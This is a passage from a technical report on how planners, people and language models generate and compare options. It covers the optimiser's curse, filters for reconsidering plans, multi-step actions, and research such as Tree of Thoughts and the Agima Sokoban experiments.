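These comparisons assume that the predicted times are right. If the riverside path takes r minutes, the constructed plan averages 23 + 0.3r minutes, so it is faster than the stored bridge plan only when r is below 30. A robot that predicts 15 minutes for the path will choose the constructed plan, with a predicted average of 27.5 minutes. If the path actually takes 40 minutes, the plan averages 35, three minutes longer than the stored plan.

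The size of a forecast error doesn't determine whether it changes the robot's choice. If the path takes 29 minutes instead of the predicted 15, the forecast is wrong but the choice is still right. When the path takes close to 30 minutes, an error of a minute or two can change the choice, though the robot then loses little time. This error doesn't affect the two stored plans, because neither uses the path, but a constructed plan may depend on an untested part of the world model.

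Records of past trips can also mislead a planner about the effects of its actions. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, discusses an imaginary gene that makes people want to smoke and separately causes cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often, but quitting would not lower their risk. Similarly, if earlier robots used the riverside path only on days with heavy traffic, the records would make the path look slow. To compare plans, a robot needs to know how long the trip would take if it chose that path today.

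When a planner searches many options, it tends to find ones whose value its model overestimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this can happen even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a planner chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The model is accurate on past data, in which treatments were assigned at random. But the planner picks a level in a region with little data, where the model predicts a large benefit and the real benefit is zero.

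The example is artificial, but simple statistical methods can behave the same way when a problem has many variables. Checking the model's average accuracy on past decisions would not reveal the fault, because the planner's choice lies outside the range of most of those decisions.

### The optimiser's curse

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect it to fall short by 0.85. With 100 such options, the expected shortfall is 2.51. These are the same best-of-n figures given earlier for the benefit of a longer list of options, but here the apparent benefit is all error because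 the options are equally good.

Usually the options differ in quality as well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, gives a formula for this case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates, ρ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and E(n) the best-of-n figure. If the estimates have no shared bias, then on average

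real gain over the average option = ρσE(n)

overstatement = (1 − ρ)σE(n)

For example, suppose the robot's estimates of the time a route would save have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and half their variance comes from real differences between routes. The best of ten routes will appear to save about 15.4 minutes compared with the average route, but will actually save about 7.7. With 100 routes, the apparent saving is 25.1 minutes and the actual saving about 12.5. Searching more routes still helps in this example, but the overestimate grows from 7.7 minutes to 12.5. If the estimation errors are concentrated in unfamiliar parts of the problem, a longer search may bring no real gain.

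The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart, because noise is then less likely to change which option looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some disappointment figures in their original paper that were affected by a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

A planner can correct its estimates by moving each one towards the value it expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of this correction. Suppose the delivery robot expects a typical plan to take 35 minutes. It estimates 32 minutes for the stored bridge plan, which it has often driven, so it keeps 90% of the difference from 35 and adjusts the estimate to 32.3. It estimates 27.5 minutes for the constructed riverside plan, which it has never driven, so it keeps only 30% of the difference and adjusts the estimate to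 32.75. The stored plan now has a slightly shorter estimated time. If both estimates had been equally reliable, the adjustment would not have changed their order.

A planner can overestimate the option it picks and still have picked the best one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing between treatments after an experiment, points out that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment doesn't need an accurate estimate of its effect. Picking the treatment with the highest raw estimate should work well for that purpose. The bias matters more when someone relies on the estimate itself, as when the clinic schedules a patient for the predicted arrival time.

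### When further computation is worthwhile

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the choice, minus the loss from the delay it causes. For the delivery robot, both are measured in minutes.

Suppose the riverside path takes 15 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 minutes with probability 0.2, and the robot could find out which by analysing traffic records at the depot. Without the analysis, it should choose the constructed plan, which averages 0.8 × 27.5 + 0.2 × 35 = 29 minutes. With the analysis, it would switch to the stored bridge plan whenever the path was slow, for an average of 0.8 × 27.5 + 0.2 × 32 = 28.4 minutes. The analysis saves 0.6 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 36 seconds.

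But both plans start with the drive to the bridge, so the robot can put off the analysis until it finds out whether the bridge is closed, and skip it if the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed, the analysis has a 20% chance of saving ten minutes, so it is worth up to two minutes of computation.

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. Fabrizio Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* discusses programs that use quicker estimates in Tileworld, a grid where a robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes appear. One program compares the robot's distance to its chosen hole with a figure based on the robot's average distance from the squares on the board and the number of new holes. Cariani doubts that these are good estimates of the value of deliberating, because they leave out how many points the new holes are worth and how close those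 holes are.

Other Tileworld programs reconsider their plans after a fixed number of steps. Sticking to a plan works better when the grid changes slowly, and reconsidering at every step works better when it changes very fast.

### Existing plans as a filter

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack propose that an agent's existing plans should limit what it thinks about. Someone who plans to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, but can ignore activities that would make them miss it. Plans can also leave details open. A person may plan to buy a book today but wait until they are at the shop to decide how to pay.

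In the design that Bratman and colleagues describe, new options come from reasoning about how to complete existing plans or from changes in the surroundings. A filter limits the agent to considering options compatible with its plans, except for certain incompatible ones that a second mechanism, the filter override, lets through. The agent compares each of these exceptions with the plan it conflicts with and may still keep the plan.

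Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. It has been sent to fix a blank screen and has brought a new picture tube:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was this worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain didn't justify the time |
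| The old tube can be repaired but won't last | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the new one | Ignores it | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and quick to compare | Ignores it | No, it missed an easy improvement |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Ignores it | Yes, comparing would have delayed important work |

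No filter can get all six cases right. If a filter let through exactly the options worth switching to, the agent could adopt them without deliberating. A more sensitive override makes the agent waste more time on cases like the repairable tube, while a less sensitive one makes it miss more easy improvements. Bratman and colleagues therefore suggest setting the sensitivity according to what is at stake. Rosie should usually reconsider when it finds a way to avoid using an expensive tube, but should usually ignore a choice between two tubes that hardly differ.

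### Reopening a settled choice

Bratman and colleagues don't specify what should trigger an override of the filter. An early Tileworld program reconsidered its choice when a new hole was worth sufficiently more points than the current one, but this rule applies only to tasks with points. It could be generalised by comparing the overall value of the two options, but Cariani objects that this takes almost as much work as the deliberation the filter is meant to avoid.

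His own rule compares options on single factors that the agent already knows or can estimate very cheaply. He calls these known determinants. The agent reopens its choice if, for at least one such factor dᵢ,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that factor. The two options must also answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next.

Suppose the delivery robot has followed its stored bridge plan to a closed bridge and is about to return to the depot. According to its map, the riverside path would get it to the ferry 15 minutes sooner. If the threshold for travel time is 10 minutes, this saving reopens the choice, and the robot deliberates fully, using any information it has about the path's condition. With a threshold of 20 minutes, it would turn back without deliberating about the path.

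The rule triggers a pointless reconsideration when an option is much better on one factor but terrible on all the others. It may also miss an option that is slightly better on every factor, even if the overall advantage is large. Cariani accepts that the filter will make mistakes, for the same reason that Rosie's does.

Thresholds also partly protect against noisy estimates. If a new plan is five minutes slower than the current one, and the robot's estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of five minutes, the new plan will look better about 16% of the time without a threshold. In those cases, according to a calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the estimate will be too favourable by about 7.6 minutes on average. A threshold of five minutes reduces these mistakes to about 2%, but it also makes the robot reject any plan that appears to save less than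 five minutes.

Cariani leaves open how to set the thresholds. He also says his rule still needs to be compared with its alternatives in simulations, in Tileworld and elsewhere.

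## Adding new actions and changing the description of the problem

A robot that reconsiders its choice of plan still builds the new plan from the actions it already has. Someone could object that such a robot only selects plans and never constructs them, because its actions, its world model and a maximum plan length together determine every plan it could ever make. On this view, the robot picks the best plan from that set just as a planner with two stored plans does, and only the size of the set differs.

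The objection is true, but it overlooks the difference between a set that someone has listed and a set that only rules define. The product of 4,817 and 6,203 is also settled before anyone works it out, but calculating it is different from looking it up in a table. A selective planner starts with a list of plans, whereas a constructive planner has to produce each plan before it can score it, and it never produces most of them.

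With three actions, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. A library has to store every sequence it offers, while a constructive planner stores three rules. If an engineer adds a fourth action, the number of sequences rises to about 1.1 trillion. The constructive planner can use the new action in its next search, but the library can't offer plans that use it until someone writes them. However, the constructive planner has to search whenever it faces a problem, which may take too long, while scoring two stored plans takes almost no time.

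### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

A planner can build only the futures it can describe with its actions and facts, however long it searches. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) give the example of a truck that must take meat to a butchery and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop. The roads don't allow pedestrians, so the driver can't reach the truck and no plan exists.

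Their method looks for the smallest change to the problem that would allow a plan with a required property. Here, starting the driver at the depot is enough to allow a six-step plan. If the user then wants the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butchery, a different starting state doesn't help, because no road leads from the coffee shop to the butchery. The method has to weaken the precondition for driving between them. In the worst case, finding such changes is often about as hard as finding a plan.

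Editing a rule changes only the description of the problem. The method identifies what would have to be different, and a person has to decide whether the description was wrong or the world needs changing. A planner that extends its own vocabulary has to settle this by experience.

### Multi-step actions

One way to extend the vocabulary is to give the planner larger parts. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define a multi-step action by three components:

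- An initiation set I, which contains the states where the action can start.
- A policy π, which gives the probability of each single action while the multi-step action is running.
- A termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For opening a door, I contains the states where a door is present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β stops the action once the door is open. An ordinary action also fits this definition as one that always stops after a single step, so a planner can put both kinds in the same list. It can also join two multi-step actions into a longer one that runs the first until it stops and then runs the second.

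The equation for forward search hardly changes, except that c(s, a) is now the average time until the multi-step action stops, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it stops in s′. The planner can look far ahead in a few steps of search because it doesn't have to simulate each turn of the knob.

Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting a multi-step action. Suppose the delivery robot treats its stored bridge plan as a multi-step action that takes 32 minutes on average. When the bridge is closed, continuing would take 50 more minutes, but the riverside path and ferry would take 35. If the robot compares these times on arrival and switches to the faster route, its average falls to 27.5 minutes.

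Multi-step actions do not enlarge the set of possible behaviours. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that single actions can always express the best policy, while a planner restricted to a fixed set of multi-step actions may be unable to express it. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a rigid door-opening skill may never find the push and jiggle that would open a sticking door, although it could have made each movement separately.

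Adding multi-step actions changes how much of the set of possible plans a planner can reach. With three single actions, there are about 200 trillion sequences of 30 steps. Suppose the planner also has four multi-step actions of five steps each, and a good plan consists of six of them. With seven choices at each of six decisions, it has only 117,649 sequences to consider. If the four new actions are useless, however, they make the search harder, because a plan of ten single actions is then one of 282 million sequences instead of 59,049.

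Multi-step actions also help a planner that uses a learned world model. If the model predicts the result of a whole multi-step action at once, it needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so fewer errors accumulate.

### Finding useful subgoals

An engineer can write multi-step actions by hand, but a system can also discover them. Klissarov and colleagues group the discovery methods by what the system learns from: its own experience, recordings of earlier behaviour, or a foundation model such as a large language model. In many of these methods, the system first invents a subgoal and then learns how to reach it.

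Doorways make good subgoals because a robot has to pass through them on the way to many different places. It can find them without knowing what a doorway is:

1. Record which states the robot can move between, and treat them as a network with a link between each such pair.
2. Form the matrix L = D − A. The diagonal of D holds each state's number of links, and A has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere.
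3. Compute the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. This gives each state a number, and linked states tend to get similar numbers.
4. Take the states with numbers closest to zero as subgoals.
5. Reward the robot in practice runs for reaching a subgoal, until it has learned a policy π that gets there.
6. Add a multi-step action with this policy. It can start wherever the policy works, and it stops at the subgoal.

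Suppose two rooms have three squares each. Every square is linked to the other two in its room, and one square in each room is also linked to a doorway between the rooms. In the first room, the two squares away from the door get the number 1 and the square by the door gets 0.73. The matching squares in the second room get −1 and −0.73. The doorway gets 0, between the positive and negative numbers, so it becomes the subgoal.

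The procedure finds a middle even in an open field, where reaching the middle is not useful. The eigenvalue can help identify such cases, because it is small when a network has a real bottleneck. It is 0.27 for the two rooms and 7 for a single room whose seven squares are all linked to one another.

Searching for subgoals also takes time. If finding the doorway takes as much computation as 50 ordinary searches and halves the computation needed for each later search, the robot has to solve 100 more problems before it has saved as much computation as it used. Klissarov and colleagues treat subgoal discovery as a trade-off between performance, experience and computation, and they expect it to work best in tasks that divide into reusable parts.

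People seem to make similar divisions. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that participants in the pruning experiment described earlier also broke the task into a hierarchy of subtasks.

### Learning new rules and new facts

A multi-step action rearranges things the robot can already do. A new action rule can add a result that its world model could not predict before, such as what happens when it turns a key in a lock. If the rules have the STRIPS form described earlier, the robot can learn one by comparing the occasions on which an action worked. Suppose it has unlocked a door three times:

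| Attempt | Has the key | Door locked | Lights on | Carrying a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the first success, the robot assumes that everything about the situation was necessary, so it lists the whole first row as preconditions. After each later success, it deletes any condition that did not hold that time. It deletes the lights after the second attempt and the parcel after the third, leaving the key and the locked door. The robot learns the effects by recording what changed, in this case that the door was no longer locked.

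This method never deletes a real precondition, because real preconditions hold every time the action succeeds. The robot may keep unnecessary conditions for a while and miss some plans, but the plans it builds will work. If there are 20 facts, of which two are real preconditions and the other 18 are equally likely to be true or false each time, then on average about nine unnecessary conditions remain after two successes and fewer than one after six.

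The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the robot observes every fact correctly, the action always has the same result, and the preconditions are a plain list of facts that must all be true. If either a key or a crowbar opens the door, the robot will succeed at least once without the key and at least once without the crowbar. It will then delete both conditions and conclude that it needs no tool.

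The method also fails if the description leaves out a relevant fact. Suppose the robot has a key and faces two locked doors, and the key opens only one of them. The robot's facts are the same for both doors, so no rule written with those facts can predict that the key will open one and not the other. The robot needs a new predicate (a new kind of fact), such as whether a key fits a door.

A robot that invented a predicate for every surprise would soon have thousands of useless ones. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, proposes a rule for when to add one, in a setting where experiences are lists of numbers and concepts are directions in space. The part of an experience u that the existing concepts cannot express is its residual, r(u). Adding a new direction v, of length 1, is worthwhile if

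Σ ⟨r(u), v⟩² > λ

where ⟨r(u), v⟩ is how far the residual extends in the new direction, the sum runs over all experiences, and λ is a fixed penalty for a more complicated description. Suppose a system can represent only the first number of each pair and encounters (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are 4 and 2, and their squares add up to 20. The system should therefore add a second dimension if λ is below 20. A direction unrelated to its errors would bring the penalty and no benefit.

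In this theory, imagined experiences count as much as real ones. If λ is 10, a single experience with a residual of 2 contributes 4, which is too little for the system to accept the new concept, but two imagined repetitions raise the total to 12, and the system accepts it. This seems too generous, because replaying one odd event doesn't make it any less likely to be a fluke. Simulation would be better evidence if it drew on something the system had not yet taken into account. The theory provides a standard for judging new concepts, not a method for learning them, and Amornbunchornvej does not test it on people or machines.

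The original objection can also be raised against adding directions, since every direction that could be added already exists in the larger space of possible experiences. The same reply applies, because nobody has listed the useful ones. But a robot's observations also limit what it can learn. If its sensors can't distinguish a key that fits a lock from one that doesn't, it may have to try the key to find out, and it can't learn a fact that affects none of its observations.

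### Planning with a simplified description

A planner can also make a problem easier by leaving facts out. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do this. Participants moved a dot to a goal through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the centre and a different set of seven blue obstacles. Everything was visible, so participants could have taken all seven obstacles into account.

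Ho and colleagues' model assigns a value to each simplified map c:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation", and |c| is the number of obstacles on the map. The plan π_c is the best one according to the map, and U(π_c) is how well it works in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point. Including an obstacle is worthwhile if it saves more than one step. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible maps. The model computes the best plan for each and assigns a higher probability to maps with a higher VOR. An obstacle's predicted prominence is the total probability of the maps that include it.

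In the first experiment, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and their ratings generally matched the model's predictions. In a second set of mazes, some obstacles mattered for planning but lay far from the best path. Participants then saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to pick the one it had occupied. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

Participants might remember some obstacles better simply because the obstacles were conspicuous or because the participants had moved past them. Ho and colleagues therefore ran two control experiments. In one, people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. In the other, they followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without having to plan. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the analysis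 accounted for both sets of control answers.

The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the start or from a bottleneck, or how often a heuristic search would run into it. For each of nine measures, removing the model from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of all the factors.

This is good evidence that people plan with simplified maps, but weaker evidence that they choose the best one. Ho and colleagues deliberately leave open how people find their maps. Their own calculation solves 128 planning problems to make one problem easier, so a person who used it would not save any effort.

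Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, offer a cheaper procedure. The planner starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate the next move.
2. Look at the real maze near the simulated position for obstacles in the way.
3. Add those obstacles to the map.
4. Forget some of the obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

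The two models differ when a maze has two equally promising routes and an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Ho and colleagues' model includes the obstacle because it affects which route is better. In the just-in-time model, the planner notices the obstacle only if the simulation happens to follow the blocked route.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed data from all nine of the earlier experiments and highlight three. In one, a memory test, their model and the older one did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The other two provide a better comparison. Participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the new model predicted which ones they would uncover with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the older one. People may therefore end up with simplified maps without comparing alternative maps.

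The just-in-time method also worked well for a computer. Chen and colleagues scored several methods on 40 randomly generated mazes by path length, amount of search and number of obstacles on the map, and the just-in-time method scored best under most weightings of these measures. Planning with every obstacle scored better when search was weighted heavily and remembering obstacles lightly, which would be reasonable for many computers. The just-in-time method also needs a scene that stays in view and obstacles that matter only at close range, so it would not suit a robot that has to plan around a bridge it cannot see.

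*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model of Ho and colleagues to driving, where a driver's simplified scene might contain only the other cars on the road. The paper aims to infer from people's behaviour what they were paying attention to. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) models a simplification that reuses parts of a map instead of omitting them. The model stores a maze as a few fragments and a program that roughly rebuilds the maze from them, then plans how to search each fragment. This can save memory but can also make the search longer, because the shortest route does not always follow the fragments.

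### How options come to mind

When people decide what to do, they leave out possible actions as well as obstacles. Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, asks what determines which actions they never consider. Like Bratman and colleagues, he thinks existing plans rule some out, but he adds that what people care about makes some limits on what they consider harder to shift than others. News of congestion would make him reconsider which highway to take, but losing a holiday would not make him reconsider repaying his brother. He argues about which limits are reasonable and doesn't test how people come up with ideas.

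Morris, Phillips and colleagues designed experiments in which participants had to think of their own options (*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*). They propose that people first think of a few actions based on how good those actions have generally been, then use the details of the situation to choose among them. In this report's terms, the generator uses values learned in advance, and the evaluator computes new ones for the current situation.

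In the first simulation, an agent had 1,000 possible actions. Looking up an action's general value took no time, working out its value in the current situation took one unit of time, and carrying it out took 25. In 1,025 units, an agent that evaluated every action could act once, one that evaluated five candidates each time could act 34 times, and one that relied on habit could act 41 times. Unless general and current values matched perfectly, the best number of candidates was between 2 and 12. This range depends on the assumed times, and a machine that can evaluate a thousand actions almost instantly would gain less from limiting the number it considers.

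In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and must avoid foods that were moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind and rated each one for how much they liked it in general and how suitable it was after surgery. Of all the foods listed, 66% were rated above the midpoint for general liking and 49% for suitability. Of the foods chosen, 85% were rated above the midpoint for suitability. In a later version, general liking was a better predictor of which foods came to mind than how often people ate them.

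These results rely on people's memory of their own thoughts, and nobody knows which foods they could have considered but did not. A second set of experiments avoided the problem of unknown options by using the months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, so the points were irrelevant to the task. In the first of these experiments, the odds that a month came to mind were about 40% higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. The points had no detectable effect on which of the remembered months people chose.

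The effect on which months came to mind was fairly small, and the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than expected. To test whether large numbers were simply more memorable, Morris and colleagues had half of a new sample of 1,787 people lose points for the months instead of earning them. Months with higher values came to mind more often when people earned points, but there was no clear effect when they lost points. Morris and colleagues suggest that the memorability of large numbers may have cancelled out the preference for better months when people lost points, or that only values learned from gains affect which options people think of.

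## Language models that write out alternative futures

A language model, too, generates options from what it learned earlier, in its case mostly from text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can therefore write a plan that nobody had stored, but nothing in this procedure makes it write a second plan or compare the two. Researchers have added comparison in several ways:

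| Arrangement | What the model writes | What competes | What does the comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | Intermediate steps, then an answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Many independent answers | Several complete chains | Final answers | A vote or a checker outside the model |
| Tree of partial answers | Possible next steps, and ratings of them | Partial answers | Outside code, usually with the model's ratings |
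| Alternatives within one text | Attempts, doubts and new attempts | Whatever the text takes up | The model, as it continues the text |

In the first arrangement, chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes steps z₁, …, zₙ before its answer. It draws each step from p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), where x is the problem. The steps can affect the answer because the model computes every token from all the text before it. But if the chain follows a single line of thought, even a long one, the system has only one candidate, so this is reaction rather than deliberation.

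In the second arrangement, a program draws many chains from the same prompt. It can return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, so if five chains end in 12, 15, 12, 9 and 12, it returns 12. Voting works only if chains can reach identical answers, which is common for sums and rare for long plans. The program can instead test each answer with a checker and return one that passes. Either way, the alternatives affect the result because the program chooses among them, but the model doesn't compare them, since no chain contains the others.

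### Tree of Thoughts

A wrong first step can ruin a whole chain of reasoning. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using code outside the model to search over partial answers. The designer chooses the size of each step, how to ask the model for possible steps, how to rate the results and which search procedure to use.

Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is:

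1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, the code sends the remaining numbers to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt to list possible next equations. A second prompt has GPT-4 rate whether 24 is still within reach as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For example, 5, 5 and 14 are sure to work because they add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The code collects three ratings for each partial answer, keeps the best five partial answers and repeats the process from those.

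Yao and colleagues tested this on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| Up to ten revisions, with notice of each wrong answer | 27% |
| Any of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Any of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one partial answer | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five partial answers | 74% |

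The two rows that begin with "any" assume a perfect checker, which would find a correct answer whenever there was one. The vote did far worse than the checker because the correct answer was rarely the most common one.

The 100 chains solved only 49% of games, so in about half the games every chain failed. If each chain had an independent 4% chance of success on every game, they would have solved about 98%. Around 60% of the chains had already gone wrong by the end of the first equation. The tree search rates several first equations before it commits to any. It solved 45% of games when it kept only one partial answer and 74% when it kept five.

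*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used about 280 model calls per game, four for each of about 70 partial answers. An ordinary program could try every path. It would choose from six pairs of numbers at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four possible operations each time, which makes (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths. Searching with a language model is more useful for problems where nobody knows how to write a program to rate partial answers.

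In this arrangement, the surrounding code stores the branches and selects which to keep, while the model generates the steps and ratings. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that the tree is really a way to generate varied prompts, which the designers tailor to each problem. They also found that GPT-4's criticisms of its own answers in this game were often wrong. The designers did choose the three steps and write the prompts. But the code pruned the tree using GPT-4's ratings and still did far better than single chains, so the ratings probably contained useful information despite their errors.

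Researchers still build such trees with code outside the language model. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) is a general system for running them, and one of its examples is again the Game of 24.

### Search within a single text

Developers now train many language models to write out long workings before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct results. In these workings, such a reasoning model can try an approach, drop it after finding an error and return to it later. The text records what the model has tried, so no outside code has to track it in a tree.

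This means a designer doesn't have to divide the problem into steps or write a rating prompt. A later attempt can also use what an earlier one revealed, which independent chains can't do. The decision to abandon an attempt is now part of the model's output, so training can improve it. One disadvantage is that the model has to process everything it has written for each new token, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

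In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested whether searching within one text is worth the computation it takes. They trained small models from scratch on Sudoku and CountDown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Some models learned from full records of a search program's work, including dead ends, and then searched within a single text. Others learned only from correct solutions and produced many independent answers, and a checker looked for a correct one among them. Given equal computation, the independent answers did better in CountDown, while searching in one text did better in Sudoku, where solutions take many more steps.

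In CountDown, the searching model copied the weaknesses of the program it learned from, which solved only 57% of the training problems. Making the model larger didn't help, although it did help the model trained on solutions. The searching model improved when Qin and colleagues left out one step of each written search, so writing everything down was evidently unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning then raised the searching model's success rate to nearly 70%, even though this training used problems the model had already seen. The model also began to solve different problems from the original program when both made the same number of mistakes, which suggests that it had changed how it searched. The CountDown models had only 17 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

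The experiment also shows why a written alternative is weak evidence that the model compared its options. A model trained on search records writes dead ends partly because the records contain them. A sentence that rejects an option may therefore have no effect on the final choice. A better test is to change what the model has written about a possible future and see whether its actions change.

### Training a model to picture its options

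*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes such a test. Its system, Agima, is a single model that reads and generates both text and images. It proposes an action, generates a picture of the result and uses the picture to choose the next action, so one network serves as the generator, world model and evaluator.

The researchers trained versions of Agima on three kinds of example, called traces:

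- Linear traces contain one sequence of actions, with a picture after each.
- Branching traces follow one main sequence but sometimes try a different action, picture its result, reject it and return.
- Forward-comparison traces picture two longer plans and then choose one.

All versions learned Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, from the same two-box puzzles. Ordinary programs found the alternatives for the traces. For branching, a program found points where another legal push would make the puzzle unsolvable and added up to three of these pushes to a trace, so the branches the model practised on were always wrong. For forward comparison, a search program worked out a second plan with a different first push. The trace recorded whichever plan succeeded as the choice, or the shorter one if both did.

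The researchers first tested the linear version on four-box puzzles, showing it the real board after every five moves. It solved 40%, compared with 2% for a version trained without pictures. They then replaced its pictures while it was planning, in Sokoban and three other tasks:

| Pictures available to the model | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
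| Blank images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Correct images of what would happen | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Blank images may have confused the model only because it had never seen any in training. The correct images are better evidence that the pictures influenced the model's actions, because they more than doubled the success rate in Pacman. However, this test used linear traces, which contain no rejected options. The researchers did not run a similar test on the pictures in branches, so the only evidence about the effect of alternatives comes from success rates.

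That comparison used two kinds of difficult Sokoban puzzle. In "Deadlock" puzzles, some legal pushes cause trouble that only becomes apparent later. "Structural Fork" puzzles offer several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. Each set had 100 puzzles, and the model had to plan the whole solution from the first image.

| Puzzle set | No pictures | Linear | Branching | Forward comparison |
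|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 12% | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 5% | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 1% | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Structural Fork, 2 boxes | 15% | 87% | 84% | 93% |
| Structural Fork, 3 boxes | 2% | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Structural Fork, 4 boxes | 1% | 22% | 32% | 22% |

Branching raised success on the Fork puzzles from 34% to 39% with three boxes and from 22% to 32% with four, but lowered it slightly with two. It also helped on two of the three Deadlock sets and made no difference on the third. These differences are small for sets of 100 puzzles. Even the ten-point gain has a standard error of about six points if the two results are independent. Together, the six results suggest a modest benefit.

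Forward comparison had a much clearer effect on two-box Deadlock puzzles, raising success from 22% to 60%, but it gave no improvement with four boxes. This may be because the model has to simulate two long plans and prediction errors accumulate along each, whereas a branch requires only one extra prediction. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The Pacman experiments tested forward comparison but not branching. The player had to collect food without being caught by a ghost, and in every test puzzle, going for the nearer food first led to failure. Forward comparison helped in all five settings. On a small grid with four food items, success rose from 22% to 54%, and on a larger one with eight items it rose from 5% to 12%. The training traces included alternatives that headed for nearer food, so the model had practised a very similar comparison.

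Part of the improvement may come from predicting the game better rather than from comparing options. Traces with alternatives give the model more actions and pictures to learn from than linear traces do, including pictures of what happens after a mistake.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained Agima further on three-box Sokoban, this time rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. They tested it on the three- and four-box sets above. The starting models had learned from a mixture of linear traces and traces with alternatives.

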